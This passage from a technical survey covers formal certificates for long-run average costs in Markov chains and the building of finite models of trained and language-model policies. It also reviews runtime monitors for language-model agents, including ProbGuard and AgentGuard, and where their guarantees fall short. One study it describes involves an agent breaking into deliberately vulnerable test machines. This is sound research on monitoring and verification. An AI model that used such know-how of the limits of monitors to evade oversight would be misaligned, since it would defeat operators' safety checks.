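These certificates also tolerate rounding errors much better than those for reachability. Any list of numbers h proves some lower and upper bound, which the checker can find by computing c + Ph − h in exact fractions. If rounding changes each entry of h by at most δ, each bound moves by at most 2δ. The value 1.8 in the example, for instance, is 20/11 rounded to two digits.

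In a chain with several bottom components, a single ρ must cover every starting state. If Degraded and Stuck both count as bad, the bad share is 1/11 from Working and 1 from Stuck, so no single pair of bounds can be tight for both. Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz, in *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2024), use certificates that combine h with a second list of numbers, g. For a Markov chain, one can let g(s) be the claimed lower bound from state s and require in every state that

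g(s) ≤ (Pg)(s) and g(s) + h(s) ≤ c(s) + (Ph)(s).

By the first condition, the expected value of g never falls as the chain runs. The previous proof then works with g(start) in place of ρ. The following numbers meet both conditions for the example chain:

| State | c | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.181 | −0.2 |
| Working | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Degraded | 1 | 0.09 | 1.8 |
| Stuck | 1 | 1 | 0 |

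They prove that an agent that begins in Start has a bad share of at least 18.1%. With both inequalities reversed, g = (0.19, 0.10, 0.10, 1) and h = (0, 0, 1.8, 0) prove that the share is at most 19%. The true value is 2/11, or about 18.2%. An operator who can tolerate 20% could confirm by hand that the agent stays within that limit, without finding the bottom components or the probabilities of reaching them.

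According to Chatterjee and colleagues, linear programming can compute the 2024 certificates for average costs, but these certificates have similar limitations to earlier proposals, which lacked a verified checker. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to a broad class of conditions on infinite runs, such as returning to a given state infinitely often.

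### Why the inequality fails for infinitely many states

A queue with no maximum length, or an agent whose memory grows without limit, needs a chain with infinitely many states. Bahari Kordabad and colleagues use a queue to show that the inequality for ρ and h can give false bounds on such chains.

At each step, a customer arrives with probability 1/3. Otherwise the server finishes serving a customer, if there is one. With a cost of 1 when the queue is empty and 0 when it is not, the average cost is the share of time the queue is empty, which is 1/2. Now let x be the number of customers and take

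h(x) = 3 · 2ˣ − 3x,

so that h is 3, 3, 6 and 15 for queues of length 0, 1, 2 and 3. With two customers, for example, c + Ph − h is 0 + (1/3 · 15 + 2/3 · 3) − 6 = 1. The result is 1 for every other length too, so the inequality holds everywhere with ρ = 1. This would "prove" that the queue is always empty.

The proof for finite chains fails here because h has no largest value. Each additional customer halves the long-run probability of a queue length but roughly doubles h. Very long queues are rare, but they contribute so much to the expected value of h that it grows in proportion to N. After division by N, the term that should vanish approaches 1/2, which is exactly how much the claimed bound is too high.

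The classical remedy requires that the expected value of h after N steps, divided by N, does not stay above zero in the limit (or below zero, for an upper bound). A checker cannot test this condition one state at a time, because it depends on where the chain is after arbitrarily many steps.

### Local conditions for infinite chains

Bahari Kordabad and colleagues replaced this limit with conditions that each involve only one state and its successors. They pick a reference state z, such as the empty queue, and a positive function w with w ≥ |h| in every state. For each state s, the weighted sum of w over the successors of s other than z must not exceed w(s). This restricts how fast w can grow along runs that have not yet returned to z, but it does not exclude every false bound, because some functions that grow like 2ˣ still satisfy it.

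The remaining conditions use a second chain to exclude these functions. This chain moves from s to t with the original probability multiplied by w(t)/w(s). Moves into z are removed, and any remaining probability leads to a new end state. Bahari Kordabad and colleagues prove that the growth of w is harmless exactly when the second chain, started from z, reaches the end state with probability 1.

In the queue, a correct certificate for ρ = 1/2 is h(x) = −1.5x. Here w can be the expected time until the queue is next empty, which is 3x for x of at least 1. The second chain then moves to its end state with probability 1/(3x) at each step and is certain to reach it eventually. To cover the false h, w would have to grow at least as fast as 2ˣ. If w doubles with each added customer, the second chain moves to a longer queue with probability 2/3 and to a shorter one with probability 1/3. The queue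 may then grow forever without the chain reaching its end state, so the false certificate fails.

Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana had already published a local rule in 2025 for proving that a chain reaches the end state with probability 1. It uses a function V that does not increase on average and a whole number U that measures progress. From every state, U must fall with positive probability. Wherever V is below a given level, U must also be bounded, and the probability that it falls must not become arbitrarily small. With this rule included, a certificate for the average cost has seven conditions, none of which involves a limit. In simple cases V and U are constant, and it is enough for the weighted sum of w over the successors other than z to be at least a fixed percentage smaller than w(s) for every s.

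The rule is sound for every chain with countably many states. It is also complete, meaning that every true bound has a certificate, for chains in which all states can reach one another, the expected time to return to any state is finite, and the long-run average of the absolute cost is finite. Every bottom component of a finite chain meets these conditions. Bahari Kordabad and colleagues believe that theirs is the first sound, complete and local rule for long-run average costs.

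### A controller that loses packets

In their case study, a controller receives measurements of a physical system over a channel that sometimes drops packets. The state of the Markov chain is the number of packets lost in a row, which has no upper limit and resets to zero when a packet is delivered. Between deliveries, the controller has to estimate the physical system's state, and the cost is the size of the estimation error.

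The average cost is finite only if α · a² is below 1, where α is the probability of losing a packet and a is the factor by which the unstable system multiplies errors at each step. Each lost packet multiplies the expected squared error by about a², while the probability of a run of losses shrinks by a factor of α with each packet. Bahari Kordabad and colleagues show that a certificate for a finite upper bound exists exactly when this condition holds, which reproduces a known threshold for such controllers.

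They also computed bounds for a system with two variables, in which the channel loses 30% of packets:

| Quantity | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Certified lower bound | 0.08970 |
| Exact value | 0.08974 |
| Mean of 200 simulated runs of 100,000 steps | 0.08972 |
| Certified upper bound | 0.28668 |

The lower bound is much tighter than the upper bound. Because the cost is never negative, a proof of the lower bound can treat long runs of losses as no worse than a run of eight, which can only make the cost look smaller. An upper bound has to account for runs of every length. A different choice of w lowered the upper bound to 0.25446, still almost three times the exact value. At a loss probability of 0.7, close to this system's threshold of about 0.756, the exact cost is 1.2 and the certified upper bound is 24.7.

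A tight certificate also exists here, because this chain is simple enough that h has an exact formula. For more complicated chains, completeness guarantees that a certificate exists but not that software can find it. A program would normally search a limited family of functions, such as polynomials. Finding a certificate proves the bound, but the bound may still be true if the search finds none. Bahari Kordabad and colleagues leave algorithms for this search to future work, along with an extension to systems in which an agent can choose its actions.

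## Turning a trained policy into a finite Markov chain

The algorithms for long-run shares, and the certificates that confirm their results, need a finite chain with known transition probabilities. A trained policy does not provide one. For example, a network that steers a car takes continuous inputs such as speed and distance. Researchers have built finite models in three ways: by dividing the continuous states into cells, by querying the policy in every state of a finite model of its environment, and by training further networks to produce a finite model from the agent's behaviour.

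### Cells and ranges of probabilities

Two points in the same cell usually have different probabilities of moving to a given cell, so each move between cells has a range of probabilities. An interval Markov chain is a finite set of states with a lower and an upper bound on the probability of every move. The probabilities of the moves from a state can take any values within their ranges that sum to 1.

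Because the probabilities of all transitions from a state sum to 1, the range for one transition can narrow the range for another. Suppose Start leads only to Working, with a probability between 0.85 and 0.95, and to Stuck, with a probability between 0.08 and 0.12. Since Stuck gets at least 0.08 and at most 0.12, Working gets between 0.88 and 0.92. Haddad and Pekergin prove the general rule in *Using Stochastic Comparison for Efficient Model Checking of Uncertain Markov Chains*. The smallest probability of entering a set of states in one step is either the sum of the lower bounds for transitions into the set or 1 minus the sum of the upper bounds for transitions to all other states, whichever is larger.

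*Efficient Verification for Stochastic Mixed Monotone Systems* (Dutreix and Coogan, 2018) gives a fast way to compute the ranges when the next state is F(x) + w, where x is the current state and w is random noise. For a large class of functions F, evaluating a related function twice, at opposite corners of a cell, gives a rectangle that contains F(x) for every x in the cell. If the noise distribution is symmetric with a single peak at zero, the probability of landing in a target cell is highest when F(x) is as close as possible to the target's centre and lowest when it is as far away as possible.

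For example, suppose x is a single number, F(x) = x/2, and the noise is normal with standard deviation 0.5. From the cell between 0 and 1, the probability of landing between 1 and 2 is at least 0.023 (from x = 0) and at most 0.157 (from x = 1). Cutting the cell in half gives two narrower ranges, 0.023 to 0.067 and 0.067 to 0.157.

On a system with two variables, Dutreix and Coogan's program took 1.1 and 14.3 seconds to answer two questions. An earlier method based on sampling took 4.8 and 51.4 hours for the same precision. But the number of cells grows quickly with the number of variables. With 50 divisions per variable, two variables need 2,500 cells and eight need about 39 trillion. A road junction with three variables took more than 15 hours and 16,403 cells, and up to 5% of the state space was still undecided.

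Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to neural policies that pick actions at random. For each cell, they bound every output of the network with mixed-integer linear programming, an optimization technique that can encode the network's layers as constraints. They convert these bounds into a lower and an upper probability for each action, and split the cell if any of these ranges is wider than a chosen threshold. Then they compute where each action leads to get new cells, and repeat the process for a fixed number of steps. This gives an upper bound on the probability of failure within that many steps.

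The size of the cells has a large effect on this bound. In a task where one car must follow another without hitting it, rectangular cells and a threshold of 0.5 gave an upper bound of 0.62 on the probability of a crash within seven steps. A threshold of 0.33 reduced the bound to 0.084 but increased the running time from 29 to 85 minutes. The best settings gave 0.031, so the first bound was at least about 20 times the true probability. Even with networks of only two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons, Bacci and Parker could typically cover no more than 6 to 20 steps within a three-hour limit.

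### The smallest and largest long-run average

The average reward of an interval chain ranges from the smallest to the largest value that any admissible transition probabilities produce. To bound the long-run share of time spent in bad states, one sets the reward to 1 in those states and 0 elsewhere, then computes both ends of this range.

"Admissible" has two meanings. Haddad and Pekergin treat an interval chain as a set of ordinary chains, one of which is the true chain. Dutreix and Coogan let the probabilities change at each visit to a state. Cells require the second meaning, because the system may be at a different point in the cell each time it returns.

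The long-run average reward has the same range whether the probabilities in each state are fixed or vary from visit to visit. *Solving Long-run Average Reward Robust MDPs via Stochastic Games* (Chatterjee, Goharshady and colleagues, 2023) shows this for a broader class of models, in which the agent also makes choices. One fixed choice of probabilities in each state gives the smallest average reward that even varying probabilities can produce, and reversing the sign of the rewards gives the same result for the largest. *Approximate Abstractions of Markov Chains with Interval Decision Processes (Extended Version)* (2018) explains that the fixed choice can be an extreme one, in which at most one probability out of each state lies strictly between its limits.

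An interval chain can be treated as a decision process whose actions are the extreme choices of transition probabilities. The 2017 method of Ashok and colleagues bounds the best average reward of a decision process, so it can bound both the largest and smallest possible averages of the chain. Value iteration can find the largest average without listing every extreme choice. Each step gives every successor its lower probability, then adds the remaining probability to the successors up to their upper limits, starting with the highest-valued.

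Chatterjee and colleagues use a different algorithm, which also works on models with several bottom components. They tested it on an icy grid with holes, where the environment could raise the probability of slipping to a neighbouring cell by up to 0.2. The algorithm took just under four minutes on a 10 by 10 grid. Their program treats two values as equal if they differ by less than 0.00001, so its result is an estimate, not a sound bound.

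A certificate can turn such an estimate into a bound. Suppose that the probability of moving from Working to Degraded lies between 0.04 and 0.06, and the probability of recovering lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Take the list h with 0 for Working and 2.2 for Degraded, and a cost of 1 in Degraded. The checker computes the largest possible value of c + Ph − h in each state:

- Working: 0.06 · 2.2 = 0.132
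- Degraded: 1 − 0.4 · 2.2 = 0.12

The share of Degraded within the component is therefore at most 13.2%. The proof adds up one inequality per step, and each inequality holds for all admissible probabilities, so the bound holds even if the probabilities change at every step. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) derives a similar bound for models with several bottom components. That bound holds for every starting state, run length and way of choosing the probabilities.

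### Why the range is sound, and why coarse cells widen it

*Formal Analysis of the Sampling Behaviour of Stochastic Event-Triggered Control* (Delimpaltadakis, Laurenti and Mazo, 2022) proves that the range contains the average reward of the original continuous system. Wherever the system is in a cell, its probabilities of moving to other cells lie within the computed ranges. Its real behaviour is therefore one of the admissible ones, so its average reward lies between the smallest and largest averages they allow. The lower bound uses the smallest reward in each cell, and the upper bound uses the largest. A partly bad cell therefore counts as good in the lower bound on the bad share and as bad in the upper bound.

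Coarse cells widen the range because the worst case assumes that the system is always at the worst point of its cell. Let Working and Degraded each be one coarse cell, with the ranges used above. Then split each into two cells, and suppose that every step into Working, or into Degraded, is equally likely to end in either half. The worst case can no longer keep the agent in the worse half all the time:

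| | One cell each | Two cells each |
|---|---|---|
| Working to Degraded | 0.04 to 0.06 | 0.04 to 0.05, and 0.05 to 0.06 |
| Degraded to Working | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.5, and 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Share of Degraded within the component | 0.063 to 0.130 | 0.076 to 0.109 |
| Bad share from Start, including Stuck | 0.156 to 0.217 | 0.168 to 0.198 |

An operator who can tolerate a bad share of 20% gets no answer from the coarse cells but a proof from the finer ones.

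Some errors that barely matter over a few steps make a long-run bound useless. Suppose the agent can never move from Working to Stuck, but the cells are so coarse that the computed range for the probability of this move is 0 to 0.00001. Over 20 steps, this adds at most 0.0002 to the upper bound on the probability of getting stuck. Over an unlimited run, the agent is certain to get stuck in the worst case, so the upper bound on the bad share is 1. Reducing the upper limit of the range to 0.000001 does not help, because it must be exactly zero. Dutreix and Coogan's method can prove that it is zero when the noise is bounded, since it can show that the system cannot reach a given cell.

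The construction of Delimpaltadakis and colleagues has a related problem. They study a controller that receives a new measurement only when the system has drifted by a set amount, and they bound the average time between measurements. Their cells cover a limited area, and a single state that the chain never leaves represents everything outside it. Their noise is unbounded, so every step has some chance of leaving the area. Their theorem extends to unlimited runs, but over such a run the chain can end up outside with probability 1, and the bounds widen to the smallest and largest possible rewards. Useful long-run bounds require proof that the system stays inside the area, or a limit on how long it stays outside. The infinite-chain certificates of Bahari Kordabad and colleagues do not need a finite abstraction, but they cover only countable state spaces, not continuous ones.

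Delimpaltadakis and colleagues come closest to asking a long-run question about a controller, but their controller follows a fixed linear formula rather than being trained, and their numerical example covers only five measurements. The studies of trained policies discussed here all concern reaching bad states. Bacci and Parker's method stops after a fixed number of steps, so it would need an extension to answer a long-run question. It can already merge a new cell into an earlier one that contains it. If every new cell were eventually merged this way, the result would be a closed interval model, to which the long-run methods apply. In the car-following task with rectangular cells and the stricter threshold, however, merging roughly doubled the upper bound, from 0.040 to 0.084.

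### Exact chains in a modelled environment

If the environment already has a finite model, cells are unnecessary. The tool COOL-MC, published by Gross, Jansen, Junges and Pérez in 2022, builds the exact induced chain, with no ranges, by querying the policy in every state the policy can reach. The size and structure of the network do not matter because the tool uses only the network's outputs.

To answer a long-run question about this chain, the operator only has to mark the bad states and run one of the algorithms for stationary distributions on it. Long-run shares provide new information when the agent's task has no end. In tasks that end, each bottom component is usually a single final state, so its long-run share is just the probability of ending there.

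Gross and Spieker extended the method to policies that pick actions at random in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024). Their version adds the successors of every action with nonzero probability. Neural policies often compute action probabilities with the softmax function, which never returns exactly zero, so the chain for such a policy may contain every state that any sequence of actions can reach.

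### Language models as policies

*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) extended COOL-MC to language models. One function turns each state into a prompt, the model generates a response, and a second function extracts an action from it. If the response contains no valid action, the software can use a default action. The verified policy consists of the model and both functions, so changing the prompt or default action may change the chain. Each prompt describes only the current state, so the model's output does not depend on earlier steps.

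They tested five small models from 2024 and 2025, with roughly 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, in three environments:

- In Taxi, a car on a grid must avoid running out of fuel.
- In Frozen Lake, an agent must cross an icy grid of 4 by 4 cells without falling into a hole. It moves in the intended direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips to one side.
- In Stock Market, a trader buys and sells shares and must not go bankrupt.

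The table gives the probability of the bad outcome for each policy, with a small network trained by reinforcement learning for comparison:

| Policy | Taxi: no fuel | Frozen Lake: falls in | Stock Market: bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | no result in 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
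| Trained network | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

These scores are a poor guide to how the much stronger models of late 2026 would perform. Gross and colleagues wanted to show that the verification works and did not try to find the best prompts.

A long-run analysis could show that Mistral's agent never reaches the goal in Frozen Lake, despite its perfect score. Its chain has four states and ten transitions. Given the positions of the holes, a chain with four states can avoid them all only if the model answers "up" in every cell of the top row, where the edge of the grid blocks that move. The agent then slides left and right along the top row forever. These four states form a bottom component, and in the long run the agent spends 1/4 of its time in each and none at the goal.

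Querying the model takes most of the time. On Frozen Lake, DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, took more than four hours for a chain of 17 states, or about 15 minutes per state. Llama took about one second per state on Stock Market. At that rate, a chain with a million states would take more than 11 days, unless several copies of the model answer in parallel. Meggendorfer's partial exploration could avoid many queries, because it never builds the parts of a chain that the agent is unlikely to reach. It would still have to query the model in every state of each bottom component it uses.

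Language models normally pick their words at random, so the same prompt can lead to different actions. Gross and colleagues fixed the random seeds so that the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Their results are exact for the policy with those seeds, but an agent that samples randomly at every step follows a different policy.

This difference can greatly change the long-run result. Suppose the agent in the example chain can also restart when degraded, which gets it stuck one time in ten, and that its language model outputs "restart" in 1% of its answers. With a fixed seed, the software would most likely record the other action, and the chain would have a bad share of 18%. With fresh sampling, the agent is certain to get stuck eventually, so its true bad share is 100%. Gross and Spieker's method would avoid this error if the action probabilities were available, but Ollama,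 the program that ran the models, did not provide the word probabilities needed to compute them.

### Learned finite models

Cells and exact chains both require a model of the environment. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, improve on a 2022 method that learns such a model from the agent's interactions. They train a network that encodes each state of the environment as a short string of bits, and a finite model of the transitions between strings. They also train a new policy that chooses actions based on the bit strings and imitates the original policy. For a simulated lunar lander with eight variables, 14 bits were enough, which gives 16,384 states.

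The guarantee covers only the new policy, so an operator who relies on it must deploy that policy in place of the original. The guarantee depends on two losses. L_R is the average difference between the true reward and the modelled one, and L_P is the average distance between the true distribution of the next encoded state and the modelled one. Both are averages over the states that the new policy visits in the long run in the real environment. Sampling gives high-probability upper bounds on both losses.

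The average difference in behaviour between a real state and its encoding is then at most

(L_R + γ · L_P) / (1 − γ).

Here γ is a discount factor below 1, which reduces the weight of an event k steps ahead to γᵏ. Delgrange and colleagues used γ = 0.99 to compute a discounted probability of failure in each finite model. Inserting their losses into the formula gives the bounds in this table:

| Task | States | L_R | L_P | Bound on the difference | Failure value in the finite model |
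|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.005 | 0.400 | 40 | 0.032 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0.014 | 0.382 | 39 | 0 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.035 | 0.649 | 68 | 0.002 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.021 | 0.131 | 15 | 0.070 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.027 | 0.540 | 56 | 0.035 |

A discounted probability always lies between 0 and 1, so a bound of 15 or more on the difference excludes no possible value. The failure values describe the finite models, and these losses do not prove that the real agents behave similarly.

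The formula fails for long-run questions even if the losses are tiny. With γ = 0.99, an event 1,000 steps ahead has a weight of only 0.00004. Long-run averages correspond to the limit as γ approaches 1, where the bound grows without limit. Small errors per step can also cause large errors in the long-run average itself. Suppose an agent moves from a good state to a bad one with probability 0.000003 per step and back with probability 0.000001, so it spends 3/4 of its time in the bad state in the long run. A model that uses 0.000001 for both moves is wrong by at most two in a million at each step, but it puts that fraction at 1/2.

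Delgrange and colleagues also prove an inequality that does not divide by 1 − γ. The distance between the original policy's long-run distribution, after encoding, and the finite model's stationary distribution is at most L_P, averaged over the original policy's behaviour, plus a second loss called the steady-state regularizer. Proven limits on both losses could bound the error in a long-run share directly, but they use the inequality only for training. They estimate the regularizer by training a network to find a maximum, and if the network misses the maximum, the estimate is too low. L_P would probably also have to be much smaller than the values in the table for such a bound to be useful.

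An agent that keeps learning causes a further problem. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) states that current estimates of the error are conservative and often assume that the agent will keep visiting the same states. Its example is a warehouse robot that has trained mainly in one corridor and then discovers a shortcut. The learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has never encountered the forklifts that use it.

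## Chains estimated from the traces of language-model agents

Nobody has a transition model of the environments where language-model agents repair software or carry out tasks on the web, and the agents' operators usually have only logs. Since 2025, several research groups have estimated Markov chains from such logs by sorting each recorded situation into one of a few states and counting the moves between them. The algorithms that bound the long-run share of time in each state also work on an estimated chain, but the bounds then hold for that chain and not necessarily for the agent. The difference between the chain's shares and the agent's depends on the data.

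### States from a safety rule, probabilities from counts

ProbGuard, first published as *Pro2Guard* in August 2025 and revised in 2026, is a monitor that intervenes when an agent is likely to break a safety rule. In one example, a household agent must not stay out of the kitchen for longer than a set time while the stove is on. Experts write this rule, and the three yes-or-no facts in it define the chain's states: whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. The chain therefore has at most eight states and leaves out everything else about the house and the agent.

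The software records runs of the agent, maps each step to one of these states and counts the transitions. In the stove example, one transition accounts for 31 of 184 recorded moves, so its estimated probability is 0.168.

Plain counting gives a probability of zero to any transition that happens not to occur in the log. ProbGuard therefore uses Laplace smoothing, which adds 1 to every count. If n(s) is the number of recorded moves out of state s, n(s, t) the number that led to t, and k(s) the number of states that can follow s, the estimate is

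P̂(s, t) = (n(s, t) + 1) / (n(s) + k(s)).

With four possible successors, the estimate of 31/184 would become 32/188, or 0.170, and a successor that never occurred would get 1/188, or 0.005. The smoothing applies only to transitions a hand-written test accepts as valid, and all others keep a probability of exactly zero. Adapting ProbGuard to a new domain took 200 to 250 lines of code, including this test.

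### The sample-size guarantee

If the log contains enough visits to every state, ProbGuard guarantees with a chosen confidence, such as 95%, that the probability of breaking the rule in the estimated chain is within ε of the true probability. An error in the transition probabilities changes the probability of breaking the rule by at most B times that error, where B is a conditioning number that the software computes from the estimated chain. The transition probabilities must therefore be accurate to within ε/B, and the required number of visits grows with B².

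B is large when the chain rarely leaves its current state. The agent that waits until it succeeds or fails, each with probability 10⁻⁷ per step, has a 1/2 chance of success. If the estimated probability of failure per step is too high by 10⁻⁷, the computed chance of success is 1/3, an error more than a million times as large as the one in the estimate.

The developers calculated how many runs they would need for ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence. In household tasks, B was between 1 and 481, and the guarantee required between 530 and about 100,000 runs. In driving, the car stayed in the same abstract state with a probability above 99.9% per step, and B was between 10⁷ and 10⁸, so the guarantee required an impractical number of runs. For driving they dropped the smoothing and used a weaker guarantee, which covers only the property the monitor checks and needs 185 to 1,016 runs. Estimating any single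 probability to within 0.1 by counting how often the event happens also takes 185 runs.

Both guarantees assume that the recorded runs are independent samples of the conditions in which the agent will work. The stronger one also assumes that the list of valid transitions is complete. Neither covers errors from a poor choice of states, as the developers acknowledge. Both concern the probability of reaching or avoiding some state, so they do not extend to the long-run share of time spent in each state.

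### Tests in driving and household tasks

The experiments used 30 runs per scenario or task, fewer than any of these requirements. The developers deliberately used few runs to test whether the monitor is useful with little data. Their results therefore measure the monitor's performance but provide no statistical guarantee on the chains it uses.

The driving tests used Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written control logic and contains no language model. The rules came from traffic law, and one requires the car to start within ten seconds once the light is green and the way is clear. Whether the car is about to break this rule depends on how long it has waited, so the software adds a countdown to the state.

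At each check, the monitor computes the probability that the car will stay within the rule, and raises a warning if this is below a threshold. The developers measured how long before each violation the warning came in seven scenarios. They also counted false alarms on safe runs from six other situations:

| Threshold | Shortest and longest warning time | False alarms on safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 and 15.84 seconds | 0% |
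| 0.5 | 0.01 and 23.02 seconds | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 and 38.66 seconds | 100% |

The monitor gave its longest warning times at a threshold where it also flagged every safe run. At the threshold with no false alarms, three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation.

In the household tests, GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024, controlled a simulated agent. When the probability of staying safe fell below the threshold, the monitor either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt:

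| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stops the agent, threshold 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stops the agent, threshold 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warns the agent, threshold 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Warnings to the agent prevented about 65% of the unsafe runs and preserved 80% of the completed tasks. Stopping the agent at the same threshold was safer, but mostly because it then got little done.

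*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, cites the 65% reduction to support the view that runtime monitoring is the most mature way to enforce safety rules on such agents. It adds that monitoring's guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. The survey rates the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of the nine main claims it examines in this field, because each of those seven rests on one or two studies in narrow domains.

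ProbGuard's chain comes from runs without the monitor. As the table shows, the agent behaves differently once the monitor adds warnings to the prompt, so an operator who wanted a long-run share for the deployed system would also need to estimate a new chain from monitored runs.

### Other chains fitted to agents

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) fits a Markov decision process while the agent is running. A developer lists the states and actions by hand, the software updates the observed frequencies, and Storm recomputes the probability of success and the expected number of remaining steps. For RepairAgent, an agent that fixes bugs, the states include understanding the bug, collecting information and trying a fix. A very high expected number of steps suggests that the agent is stuck in a loop. Koohestani acknowledges that such monitoring cannot prove anything about paths the agent has not taken.

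Listing states by hand is laborious, and the list goes out of date when the agent changes. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) instead grows a decision tree from the logged variables and uses its leaves as the states. Each branch tests a condition, such as whether the agent has written any files yet, chosen to best predict which tool the agent will use next. Koohestani and colleagues tested the software on 1,000 runs of random file operations and 1,000 runs with deliberate anomalies. It detected unusual run lengths and ratios of reading to writing, but it also raised many false alarms for the ratios. They suspect that some states lump together situations that differ, and they left a step that would split such states to future work.

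*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents TraceToChain, which automatically groups similar steps into states and reports an uncertainty range for each transition probability. On chains for seven agent designs, the typical 95% range was about 0.11 wide and the widest was 0.34. In a separate test, TraceToChain fitted a chain to 200 runs for each design and predicted what fraction of 200 further runs would succeed within a given number of steps. The predictions were off by at most 0.053. However, the runs were generated from Markov chains with some noise added, so this test shows only that TraceToChain can recover a chain when the data come from one.

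*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that tries to break into deliberately vulnerable computers. A language model first sorts the agent's commands and the computer's replies into categories. The learning algorithm then arranges the recorded sequences in a tree and merges branches with similar continuations. Two states can have the same label if the agent's earlier steps affect what it does next.

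Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used 20 runs per computer. In the chain learned for one computer, every observed path ends in a successful break-in, and the agent exploits a certain weakness immediately in 30% of cases. If all 20 runs succeeded, the true probability of failure could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. If each run met the weakness once, the 30% is uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way. Chains this rough can still be useful. When a much smaller model was given advice drawn from the learned chains, it succeeded in 17 of 60 attempts, up from 3 of 60.

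*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) reports that compact finite-state machines, extracted from logs in milliseconds, can predict failures and signal a monitor to stop a run early.

These projects analyse single tasks, and none computes a long-run share. In TraceToChain's model, for instance, every run ends in success or failure. TriCEGAR assumes that a transition missing from the log cannot happen, while TraceToChain gives it a small probability. For an agent that never stops, this choice can determine the long-run share.

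### What sampling error does to a long-run share

Suppose an operator wants to estimate the example chain from a log. For simplicity, the operator already knows that the agent recovers from Degraded with probability 0.5, and only has to estimate the probability of moving from Working to Degraded, whose true value is 0.05.

Hoeffding's inequality limits the error of an observed frequency. After n independent trials, the chance that the frequency is off by more than ε is at most 2 · exp(−2nε²). For this to be at most 5% with ε = 0.01, the log must contain

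n = ln(40) / (2 · 0.01²) ≈ 18,400

visits to Working. If the observed frequency is 0.05, the true probability then lies between 0.04 and 0.06 with 95% confidence. The share of Degraded within {Working, Degraded} is a/(a + 0.5), where a is this probability, so it lies between 0.04/0.54 ≈ 0.074 and 0.06/0.56 ≈ 0.107.

Computing the share for the estimated chain to within 10⁻⁶ adds nothing, because the data barely support the first digit of the result, 0.090909. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that precision for even the transition probability only after 1.8 trillion visits. For an estimated chain, the rough bounds that value iteration gives after a few steps are usually good enough.

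Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, a probability near 1/2. ProbGuard uses a sharper formula that depends on the observed frequency and needs only about 3,900 visits when that frequency is 0.05. But the operator will usually have to estimate the recovery probability too, and Degraded occurs only a tenth as often as Working. With 18,400 visits to Working and 1,840 to Degraded, Hoeffding's inequality gives a joint 95% range of 0.068 to 0.116 for the share of time spent in Degraded.

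A standard perturbation formula covers chains of any size. It uses the same list h as the certificates for average costs. Let P be the true chain with shares π, and P̂ the estimate. To study the share of one state, set the cost c to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. If the estimated chain has a single bottom component and ρ̂ is its share for the state, there is a list h with ρ̂ + h = c + P̂h. Adding (P − P̂)h to both sides gives

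ρ̂ + h + (P − P̂)h = c + Ph.

Now average both sides over the states with the weights π. As in the proof of the 2023 method's bounds, the terms h and Ph cancel, which leaves

true share − estimated share = π(P − P̂)h.

In the example, h is 0 for Working and 20/11 for Degraded. If the true probability of degrading is 0.06 instead of 0.05, the error in Working is 0.01 · 20/11 ≈ 0.0182. Working has a true share of 0.893, so the formula gives a difference of 0.0162, which is exactly the gap between Degraded's estimated share of 0.0909 and its true share of 0.1071.

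The operator can bound the difference without knowing π. Suppose that in each state, the estimate assigns at most a fraction e of the probability to the wrong successors. Then the estimated share is off by at most κ · e, where κ is the largest entry of h minus the smallest. This κ is the condition number of the share, although some texts define it with an additional factor of 1/2. It also equals the state's estimated share multiplied by the longest expected time to reach that state from any other. For Degraded, κ is 1/11 · 20 = 20/11, so an error of e = 0.01 changes the share by at most 0.0182.

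*Measuring the Unmeasurable* gives a similar formula for the probability that an agent eventually succeeds. A small change to a state alters this probability by roughly the expected number of visits to that state multiplied by the change in the chance of success from its successors.

Condition numbers are large for slow chains. If the agent degraded with probability 0.0005 and recovered with probability 0.005, the share of Degraded would still be 1/11, but κ would be 182 instead of 1.8. To get the same precision, the operator would have to know the transition probabilities a hundred times more accurately, which would take about 420,000 visits to Working by the sharper formula and 184 million by Hoeffding's inequality. Value iteration is also slow on this chain, whose second eigenvalue is 0.9945, but running more steps makes up for that without waiting for more data.

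According to *Minimax Learning of Ergodic Markov Chains*, any method of learning a chain from one long run needs a number of steps that depends on the chain's spectral gap, which measures how far the other eigenvalues are from 1, and on the long-run share of steps spent in its rarest state. Rare states require a long log because the log must contain visits to them. An agent that spends about one step in a million in Breach would need about 20 billion steps to make 18,400 visits there.

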